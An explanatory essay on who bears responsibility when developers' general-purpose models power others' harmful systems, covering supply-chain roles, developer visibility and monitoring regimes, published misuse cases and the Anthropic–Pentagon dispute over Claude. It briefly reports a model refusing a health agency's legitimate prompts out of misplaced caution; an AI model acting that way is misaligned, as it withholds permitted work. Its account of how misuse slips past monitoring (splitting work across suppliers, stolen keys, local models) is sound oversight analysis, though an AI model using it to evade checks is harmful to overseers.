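# When a general-purpose AI model becomes part of a harmful system built by others: who is responsible, and who must check

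## How does a general-purpose model end up inside someone else's harmful system?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can carry out many kinds of task, such as summarising documents, writing computer code or describing images, because its developer, the organisation that trains and supplies it, trained it on very large and varied data. Other organisations build the model into their own products, such as customer-service chatbots, companion apps, police software and military planning tools. Some of these products hurt people. The developer did not build or use these products, but they would not work without its model. How far is the developer responsible for the harm, and who should have checked, before anyone was hurt, whether the product was safe and lawful?

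A model is different from the system built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other software. A model can contribute to an arrest or a loan refusal only as part of a system, which either takes the action itself or leads people to take it.

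### One chain from end to end

In this invented example, a developer with no police product in mind trains a language model on text from across the internet, then refines it by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The result is a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer decides which data to use, which requests the model should refuse and who may buy access, and everyone later in the chain inherits those decisions. It also writes a usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may and may not do with the model.

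A cloud company runs the model in its data centres and sells access to it. This host decides which customers get an account, where their data is stored and what usage records to keep. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) points out that one company often fills more than one role, and that some cloud hosts also train models and sell finished applications. In the paper's terms, an organisation is "upstream" of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient is "downstream".

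A small software firm now buys access to the model. It wants to sell detectives a tool that ranks suspects, which makes it the integrator, the organisation that builds the model into a larger system. The firm writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything a detective types. The instructions are to compare each person with the description of the offence and give a score from 0 to 100. The firm also adds retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. The store holds police records, as well as vehicle sightings and address files that the firm has bought. Finally, the firm writes ordinary software that sorts the scores and shows ten names on a screen. It never changes the model's weights. This is realistic, since Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible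 AI in criminal justice*, expect most police tools to rest on commercial general-purpose models and describe further training on police data as rare.

A police force buys the tool and becomes the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system. The force decides which offences justify a search, which records to load, and whether an officer must read the documents behind a score before acting on it.

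Then a burglary is reported. The retrieval software matches a man to the arrest record of someone else with the same name. The model summarises the record accurately, the scoring wrongly puts him at the top of the list, and two officers short of time arrest him. He spends two nights in a cell and loses his job. He had no part in any of the decisions above and has probably never heard of the developer.

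Real products already look much like this. Flock Safety, a US company that runs networks of number-plate cameras, has built a tool called OS Investigate, which it says is still in testing. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, whose reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The tool can connect vehicle scans with case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs and commercial identity databases. Fourteen of the prompts WIRED examined work without a plate, a name or a physical description. An officer can describe a pattern of movement in a given area and period, and the tool lists the vehicles or people that match. According to Gizmodo, the tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts, each of which officers can edit. An officer who rewrites a prompt is doing a little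 of the integrator's work, so the roles of integrator and deployer can overlap in daily use.

### Why a harmless part can make a harmful whole

In the invented case, the harm came from a loose name match, a score that looked more precise than it was, and officers who trusted that score, not from an error in the model's output. If a clerk who knew whose record it was had asked for the same summary, the model could have produced the same text without harming anyone.

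Safety engineers hold that safety belongs to the whole system and never to a single component, a principle that *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the surroundings that shape a model's behaviour in an AI product, including prompts, retrieval, connected tools and users' routines. It also points out that a developer may update a model while an integrator is renting it, a difficulty that aircraft makers do not have because they freeze their software after certification. After such an update, the integrator's earlier tests may no longer be valid for the tool that detectives are using.

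Even a small change in a model's surroundings can affect its output. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models to rank sets of four cases, such as candidates for an organ transplant, by priority. They kept the cases the same and moved one fact about the user from the user's message to the system prompt. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. In one transplant task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

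The models in that experiment date from 2024, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about current ones. The layering of instructions is less likely to change. Developers and integrators add layers of hidden instructions to the same model, and Neumann and colleagues observe that most of the parties see only their own layer. In the suspect-ranking tool, one careless sentence in the firm's system prompt could reorder the names without the police force or the developer knowing.

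The model itself can also contribute to the harm. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that a flaw upstream can spread to countless products downstream. For example, language models sometimes invent details. Calder and colleagues describe how an invented detail in a witness statement can make a weak case look strong enough to charge. It can also make a strong case fail, if the defence spots the addition and uses it to discredit the witness. Here the fault starts with the model, though the harm still depends on police treating its output as evidence. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) go further and argue that personal data in the training material makes commercial models a link between ordinary people's online traces and military surveillance and target lists. If they are right, a developer that trains on such data has added something specifically useful for surveillance,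 whatever it intended to sell.

The ranking tool is a decision-support system, software that informs a human decision without carrying it out. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey military systems of this kind in *Stop Saying "AI"* and argue that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context and limits than on the system itself. That view places a good deal of responsibility on the deployer, the party furthest from the people who trained the model.

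### Three ways to supply a model

How far the developer can influence any of this depends heavily on how the model reaches the integrator.

With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers send it requests over a network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes several levels of hosted access: some customers can only use an app, others can connect their own software, and others can also train the model further. The weights stay with the host at every level. A developer that hosts its model can monitor and limit use, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out. If the developer learned of the wrongful arrest, it could close the software firm's account the same day.

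An isolated installation is a copy of the model that runs on a customer's closed network. A police force or an army might insist on one to protect secret files. The developer still knows who the customer is and has a contract with it, including a usage policy if the parties agreed on one. But the developer cannot see the requests, and it relies largely on what the customer chooses to report about how the tool performs.

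Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The software firm could build its whole product on such a file, and the developer might never learn that the firm exists. Some developers attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models, but those conditions cannot disable a copy of the model. Hosting sites can take a file down, but people can keep using copies they have already saved. Open weights also let small firms and researchers study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

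### Cause, blame, liability and the duty to check

People who say that a developer "is responsible" for a harm may mean any of four things, and evidence for one does not prove the others.

They may mean that the developer helped to cause the harm. This is true in the burglary case, since there would have been no ranking without the model. But the cloud host, the seller of the address files and the company that made the chips also helped to cause it. Because so many parties cause harm in this sense, it does little to settle who is responsible.

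Moral responsibility is a judgment about blame, and it depends on what each party knew and could have done differently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how that knowledge is split among the parties. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not the eventual uses. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Deployers understand their own work best but may not know about the weaknesses found further up the chain. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so nobody knew of them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes Helen Nissenbaum's account of it, in which the acts that most directly produce a mishap often lie far from where someone made the decision. For example, the officers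 who made the arrest had no say in how the software matched names.

Legal liability means that a court can order a party to pay or can punish it after harm has occurred. It only partly overlaps with blame. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay even if it took every care. A company can also behave badly in ways that no law covers.

A review duty applies earlier, requiring a party to check before or during use whether a system would be unlawful or dangerous. A party can breach this duty without hurting anyone. If the law required the software firm to test its name matching and the firm shipped the tool without doing so, it breached the duty that day, even if every match so far had been correct. A firm that tested carefully may have met its duty even if a wrongful arrest follows. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022)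 draws a similar line between forward-looking and backward-looking senses of accountability.

A sensible legal system might well make one party responsible for testing and another for compensation. The software firm could have tested the name matching more cheaply than anyone else, but it may also be the party least able to compensate the man who lost his job.

### When does a contribution count?

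Every legal system has to decide how far back along a supply chain responsibility for harm extends. A shop that sells a crowbar is not normally liable for a burglary committed with it, but the shopkeeper might be if he heard the plan before handing it over. A contribution test is a rule for deciding when someone's part in another's harm is enough to create a duty or liability. Some tests depend on what the supplier knew, others on whether the component was defective or how closely the supplier worked on the finished product. A few use a numerical threshold. Khlaaf and colleagues note that US export rules can apply to a foreign-made item once controlled American content makes up 25 percent of it.

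Four bodies of law offer tests that might fit a general-purpose model:

- Weapons law requires many states to review new weapons and means of warfare (equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack), and its export branch controls the sale of certain parts and software abroad.
- The law on aiding wrongdoers holds a supplier liable for another's wrong when its help was significant enough and it had the required knowledge or intention.
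- Product liability makes the maker of a component pay for harm that a defect in the component causes, and the European Union's revised directive, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, extends this strict liability to software.
- AI regulation, above all the EU's AI Act, assigns duties to the different parties along the chain and can treat a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider.

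All of these are harder to apply to general-purpose models. A company that designs a bomb sight knows what the sight is for, but the developer in the burglary case did not choose how its model was used and may have learned of the use only from the news. That defence is weaker if a developer advertises to police forces, adapts its model for them or makes an exception to its usage policy for them.

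The same model also serves many lawful users. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in early 2026. Within policing alone, the 15 tasks that Calder and colleagues list include translating victims' statements and blacking out names in documents, which draw on much the same language skills as the summary that led to the wrong man being locked up. A developer can hardly remove a model's ability to summarise arrest records without removing its ability to summarise other documents. If the developer had to answer for every misuse, lawful users would face higher prices or blanket refusals. But scale also counts against the developer, who knows that with so many customers some harmful use is almost certain. Contribution tests differ sharply on whether such general knowledge is enough or the developer must know of a particular customer and a particular wrong.

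The number of suppliers also makes responsibility hard to assign. Starting from 36 model providers, Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map business relationships among about 9,700 organisations, though the map leaves out private deals. They warn that responsibility and liability fragment when so many organisations build a system together. If ten suppliers each contribute a tenth and the law holds only major contributors responsible, none of them is liable for the arrest. Extending the law to every contributor would make the chipmaker a defendant alongside the firm that wrote the name-matching software. The model developer is hard to place between these two because its share in any single harm may be small, but one change to a hosted model can affect every product that runs on it.

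## What can a developer see of what others build with its model?

Each time a detective uses the suspect-ranking tool from the burglary example, the software firm's program sends the model a request. If the model runs on the developer's computers, they receive the firm's system prompt, the police records that the retrieval software picked out, and the detective's question, and they send back the answer. An employee of the developer who read this traffic would soon realise that the firm is scoring people as burglary suspects. But they could not tell that the arrest record belongs to another man with the same name, because the name matching happens on the firm's machines. The traffic would not show the arrest itself either.

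The developer of a hosted model can in principle see the model's inputs and outputs, which account is paying, and how heavily that account uses the model. Many products also let the model make tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as search a database or send an email. The developer can see the call, and the result if the integrator's program passes it back to the model, but usually not what the other software does with the data. A companion app with a million users may send all their messages through one account, so the developer knows which company runs the app but not that a particular message comes from a fourteen-year-old.

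Contracts determine how much of this traffic the developer may keep and who may read it. The leading companies rewrote those contracts more than once in 2026.

### Standard terms and zero retention

OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" on customers who connect their own software to its models. The logs can hold prompts, responses and scores from classifiers, which are programs that check text or images for signs of misuse. OpenAI deletes the logs after 30 days unless the law requires the company to keep them longer or it needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar rule, with an exception for material the company needs to enforce its usage policy. Thirty days is short compared with the life of a product. If the arrested man's lawyer wrote to the developer three months later, the log of the request to summarise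 the wrong record would probably be gone.

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI grants this only to customers it approves, and makes them responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. OpenAI still keeps account details, billing information and usage statistics. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under these agreements. Whatever the customer's privacy settings, OpenAI keeps an image for a person to review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in it.

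Automated checks still run under zero retention, so the developer can refuse a request as it arrives, but it can't review it later. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several.

OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to a legitimate customer such as a bank but also warns one that has something to hide.

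Anthropic has stricter retention rules for its most capable models. Since June 2026, it has by default required conversations with these models to be kept for at least 30 days. *Covered Models* lists them as systems with elevated risk if misused, currently the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and that an espionage campaign may be recognizable only when someone considers many requests together. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter.

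Many business customers found even this unacceptable, and both companies have since designed ways to look for patterns without holding the content themselves. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version that also lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, but sends the alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate.

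This difference matters a great deal when the customer's own product is the problem. A bank will want to know that a thief is using an employee's login, and Anthropic designed its scheme with large banks. But a firm selling an unlawful surveillance tool would learn from the same alert only that the monitoring had detected it. Anthropic also has real-time classifiers and a usage policy. While the new scheme rolls out, it is letting eligible customers use zero retention for their internal business applications, but both defences still apply to all of that traffic.

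### When a cloud company stands in between

Many integrators rent the model through a cloud company and never deal with the developer. The cloud company may be the only party able to read their requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to an expert on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer forum, the developer delivers its model and Amazon copies it into accounts that only Amazon's team can enter. The developer therefore has no access to customers' prompts, the model's answers or the usage logs.

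For a few months in 2026, Anthropic's strongest models were an exception. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Amazon has since dropped this arrangement. Under AWS's current *Data retention* rules, it shares no content with any developer, even if a customer still has the old sharing setting on. For the Fable models, Amazon stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access.

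According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon itself stores all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, only what a classifier has flagged for OpenAI's closed models, and nothing for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8. If Amazon suspects a violation, it can email the customer to ask how it uses the service, and can suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or fails to reply. Neither AWS document describes a procedure for telling the developer what Amazon's reviewers find.

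The arrangements also differ between products within a single cloud. Anthropic sells a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS, where it handles the retained data itself. So two police forces could use the same model in Amazon's data centres, but different companies would be able to read their requests. Microsoft's cloud had a similar division in early 2025. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), Microsoft kept prompts to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, and OpenAI could not access them.

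How much a developer can see is therefore partly a commercial choice. Anthropic lost its view of Fable 5 customers on Bedrock within months, although nothing about the model required the change. When a developer says it could not see how a customer used its model, it is reasonable to ask whether the developer had agreed to terms that kept it from seeing.

### Isolated installations and open weights

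When a model is installed on an isolated network, the developer sees only what the customer reports. The developer can withhold new versions and technical support, or end the contract, but the copy already on the network may keep working. How much Anthropic can see of Claude on military networks has since become an issue in court.

With open weights, the developer has no user account to examine or suspend, though it may find public traces, such as a news report or a product page that mentions its model.

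| How the integrator gets the model | What the developer can observe | What it cannot observe | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer, standard terms | Account, volume, prompts, outputs and tool calls, usually for up to 30 days | The integrator's other software, most end users, what people do with an output | Refuse requests, update the model, suspend the account |
| Hosted by the developer, zero retention | Account, volume and automated checks on each request as it arrives | All of the above, and the content of past requests | The same, with less evidence to act on |
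| Rented through a cloud company such as Amazon | Its agreement with the host, and some customers' identities where it helps approve them | Customers' prompts and outputs, which the host may keep | Set conditions for access, supply new versions, ask the host to act |
| Isolated installation | The customer's identity and whatever the customer reports | Prompts, outputs and volume | Withhold updates and support, end the contract |
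| Open weights | Public traces only | Nearly everything, including who has a copy | Change future releases, but nothing about copies people already hold |

### Why most alarms are false

A developer with full access to its model's traffic still has to find the harmful systems in it. No company can have people read everything, so classifiers sort the traffic first. Anthropic added a classifier in September 2026 after testing how well models could locate people from fragments of information and engineer drones to strike moving targets. The company's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that, for some of these tasks, models could do what only a few highly trained experts could do before.

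The difficulty is that harmful systems are rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer handles 10 million requests in a day and that 100 of them come from harmful systems. Its classifier is very good: it catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. It therefore raises 95 true alarms. But 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,900 requests is about 10,000 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are true is

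95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94 percent.

A reviewer would read about 106 flagged requests for every one that came from a harmful system. At five minutes each, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 840 hours. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, to about one request in 100,000. The developer could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the 100 requests from harmful systems.

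Automatic refusal is still practical at this error rate, since it blocks only one harmless request in a thousand. Suspending an account after a single alarm is much harder to justify, because the account almost certainly belongs to someone harmless.

A check for scams can flag innocent requests, because someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine sends the model much the same words as a scammer who asks it to improve the message. In October 2025, CyberScoop reported OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them.

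### What whole accounts add

Counting alarms by account can solve much of this problem. Suppose the same 10 million requests came from 10,000 accounts that sent 1,000 each, and that two of those accounts sent all 100 harmful requests, 50 each. Those two would each set off about 48 alarms, while an innocent account would set off one on average. If false alarms fell at random, an innocent account would have roughly a one in ten million chance of reaching ten. Reviewing every account with ten or more alarms would then pick out the two harmful accounts and almost certainly no others.

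In practice, false alarms are concentrated in certain accounts. A charity that helps fraud victims would paste in scam messages all day and set off more than ten alarms in a morning. Someone still has to review the account to work out what it is for, which the content often makes clear. For instance, the integrator's system prompt usually arrives with every request and describes what the product does. An account's history can also reveal a plan that no single request shows. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an explanation that requests which look like ordinary research on their own may together reveal an attempted cyberattack.

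The method fails when the harmful work is spread thinly across many accounts. If 100 accounts had sent one harmful request each, each would set off about two alarms, but about a quarter of innocent accounts would also set off two or more by chance. To find the harmful accounts, the developer would first have to link them through signs such as shared payment details, working hours or phrasing.

Splitting a project into parts also makes a harmful system harder to recognise, because most of its parts are ordinary. In one case from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), users asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, download videos for analysis and send warnings. The model replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but gave no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI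 recognised the purpose because the users had described the whole system. A request only for help with storing logs could have come from a newsroom or a marketing agency.

If the builders also use several suppliers, each supplier may see only ordinary parts like these. One company's model might translate, another's might write code, and a third might do the analysis on the builders' own machine. No supplier would then have the complete account history the method depends on.

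Account names are also weak evidence. The users who asked for the surveillance system connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Criminals can also use a stolen access key, in which case the account name identifies the victim of the theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who stole AI access keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

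### How suppliers found out

Developers often learn what a harmful system does because its builders tell the model. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), for example, describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who asked for sales pitches for a tool that would read posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, find calls to attend human-rights protests, and send its findings to the Chinese authorities. Another account in the group asked ChatGPT to edit and debug code that appeared to run the tool. The code mostly referred to a different model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

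OpenAI banned the accounts but could not stop the tool, and it reported that it had no "visibility" into whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. Its model had helped with editing and debugging. The code named Meta's model for the surveillance itself, so if the code ran, Meta's model would have analysed people's posts. Meta had no account to inspect or ban, and could not see the project at all. A rule that based responsibility only on what a supplier knew would therefore place more responsibility on OpenAI than on Meta in this case.

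OpenAI could see much more of a romance scam that it traced to Cambodia, because the scammers used its models for nearly everything. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how social media advertisements sent Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks". One customer in the group had connected its own software to OpenAI's models, which put it in the position of an integrator. The scammers also asked ChatGPT how to make that connection, and one user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. The group had ChatGPT write daily reports giving the sum they hoped to extract from each victim.

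OpenAI could therefore ban both the chat accounts and the integrator, but it knew the effects only from the scammers' own messages. These suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. OpenAI does not explain which signal first drew its attention.

In another case from the same report, OpenAI discovered that an operation had gone ahead after its model refused to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model declined. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators searched the web for a hashtag in the report and found matching posts on several sites, though most of the posts had attracted little or no attention. The posts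 did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and the user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI would probably not have known that the campaign went ahead if the user had edited the status report without ChatGPT.

Anthropic's investigators found surveillance systems that depended more heavily on the company's model, Claude. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises several cases from the company's September report. In Mali, a single consultant working for national security authorities used Claude to build a system that gathers data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. In China, one office gathering intelligence on religious affairs had replaced many teams of analysts, using an AI assistant that produced thousands of investigations a month. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says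 it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the report also covers software for conventional weapons, including missiles and armed drones, in three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Chinese office and the Malian consultant left different kinds of evidence. An office that sends every investigation through a hosted model creates a continuing record, and the developer can interrupt its work by closing the account. A consultant who uses the model to write software may end up with a finished program. If that program no longer needs Claude, closing the account stops further development but does not delete the dossiers.

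Outsiders have to discover what others build with an open-weight model. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (2026), Küsters and Conradie write that Russia's military currently depends on open-weight civilian models from other countries, citing research by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They do not name the models or military systems in that passage, so readers cannot tie the claim to any one developer. A company whose model was among them could learn of its use by reading Bondar's research.

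These cases are a skewed sample. The companies choose which ones to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Builders who worded their requests carefully, bought access through a cloud company or ran everything locally are less likely to appear. The reports are good evidence that developers can sometimes recognise a harmful system from their own traffic, but they don't show how many such systems developers miss.

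### The case against watching more

Requiring developers to keep more data could help them find harmful systems, but the people in that data would have a strong reason to object. Logs from the suspect-ranking tool would contain arrest records, home addresses and vehicle sightings, mostly of people who had done nothing wrong. If the developer stored these logs, its staff and anyone who broke into its systems could read them, and none of the people in the records would have agreed to that.

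Businesses have their own secrets to protect. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. An integrator's system prompt and source code may be the most valuable things it owns, and some developers sell applications that compete with their customers' products. When Fable 5 came to Bedrock with compulsory data sharing, the security analysts at Securosis objected that customers had chosen Amazon as a neutral go-between and that "the broker is now a passthrough". Amazon later kept the data and the review inside its own cloud, which met that objection.

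Monitoring also costs money, and the companies are still working out who pays. Anthropic doesn't charge for its new scheme, but customers who store the data in their own cloud accounts pay for the storage and for moving data in and out. Large banks can afford that and the staff to investigate alerts, but a small firm like the one behind the ranking tool might leave the alerts unread.

Competition pushes developers to retain less customer data. OpenAI announced a zero-retention safety system while Anthropic still required most business customers to accept 30 days' storage for Fable 5. Axios drew the contrast in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic was temporarily offering zero retention to eligible customers. A developer also has a reason not to look for harmful uses if it fears that knowing about them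 could make it liable.

Anthropic's September report complicates its argument for compulsory retention. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, all the misuse in the report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the compulsory rule does not cover. Fable 5 had been available for less than three months of the period it covers, and its extra safeguards may have kept attackers away. The cases still show that investigators could catch serious misuse under the ordinary terms, but not how much misuse occurred in accounts with zero retention, where investigators had far less to examine.

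Stricter monitoring may also drive away the people it is meant to catch. In February 2025, Axios noted that as open models grow more powerful, hostile groups may run more of their work locally, where it is harder to detect. The protest-monitoring tool's code already named a locally run model, Llama, for its central task. Retaining more data would have given OpenAI a longer record of the debugging but no information about anyone the tool may have watched.

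## What happened when Claude was built into military systems?

The fullest public account of how a general-purpose model comes to be used by a military comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. They argued for months, first privately and then in the press, over what the military could do with Claude. In March 2026 Anthropic sued in two courts, and both sides had to describe their arrangements in sworn statements. The lawsuits concern procurement, free speech and fair procedure, so no judge had to decide whether Claude had contributed to an unlawful attack, or who would be responsible if it had.

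### From Palantir's platform to Claude Gov

Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence customers on its own platform. Under this arrangement, Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the integrator and the military the deployer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also dates the agencies' use of Claude to 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through platforms that Anthropic's partners run. Other defence contractors include Claude in products they sell to the government, or use it to help build them.

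The Pentagon seemed content with Anthropic. Its security agency vetted the company for 18 months and then cleared it to support top-secret work. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two restrictions that later caused the dispute were in Anthropic's terms throughout.

In early 2026, newspapers reported that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again in the air campaign against Iran. In the Iran campaign, they said, Claude helped suggest and rank targets as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. These accounts relied largely on unnamed sources.

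The court records confirm less. According to an April 2026 court order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with "various military operations" in 2024. A later ruling mentions a disagreement about using Claude in an overseas operation that was still under way. The California judge, Rita Lin, recounts a similar episode without naming the operation or the software vendor involved. None of these passages explains what Claude did. It might have summarised reports for a planning team or proposed a building to strike, and whether such a model needs a weapons review could depend on which of these it did. The evidence that Claude helped with military operations is therefore strong, but the evidence that it helped choose targets comes from journalism.

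### What Anthropic could see and stop

Commercial versions of Claude have three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and makes customers accept a usage policy. The safeguards on Claude Gov are much more limited. A monitor records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. Nobody disputed these facts in the California case.

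Once the military has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot alter that copy or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one and offer it as a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

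That leaves the usage policy. The partners that supply the Pentagon had agreed to a military version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Lin describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

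If an analyst on a closed military network asked Claude to compile profiles of several thousand American protesters, the monitor might record a high risk score, but nobody at Anthropic would see it. If Claude compiled the profiles, Anthropic would not know unless someone told the company.

The model might also refuse, because every copy keeps the restraints it was trained with. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts. The refusals were an unintended result of the model's general caution, which was misplaced in that setting. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

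Training a model to enforce the two contractual limits would be hard. A request to match a list of phone numbers with a list of addresses looks much the same whether the people listed are foreign soldiers or American citizens, so a model trained to refuse one would probably refuse both.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

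Under such a provision, the law is the only limit on use, and in practice the customer's lawyers are the first to interpret it. This matters most where the law is silent or out of date. For example, an agency might be free to buy location records from a data broker. With a capable model, it could combine them with social media posts and property records to produce a file on everyone who attended a rally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance of Americans that AI makes possible.

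Amodei also told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said that in surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' capabilities and "failure modes", and were not a criticism of the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

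This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the one on surveillance. A developer can measure reliability, and a restriction based on it can lapse when a better model passes the tests. Part of the surveillance objection would remain even if Claude worked perfectly, because that part concerns how much the state should be able to learn about its citizens. A company may refuse to sell for that reason, but knowing how a model works gives it no special authority on the question. The Pentagon also had its own evidence about Claude from tests on military tasks, though Anthropic knew far more about how it had trained the model.

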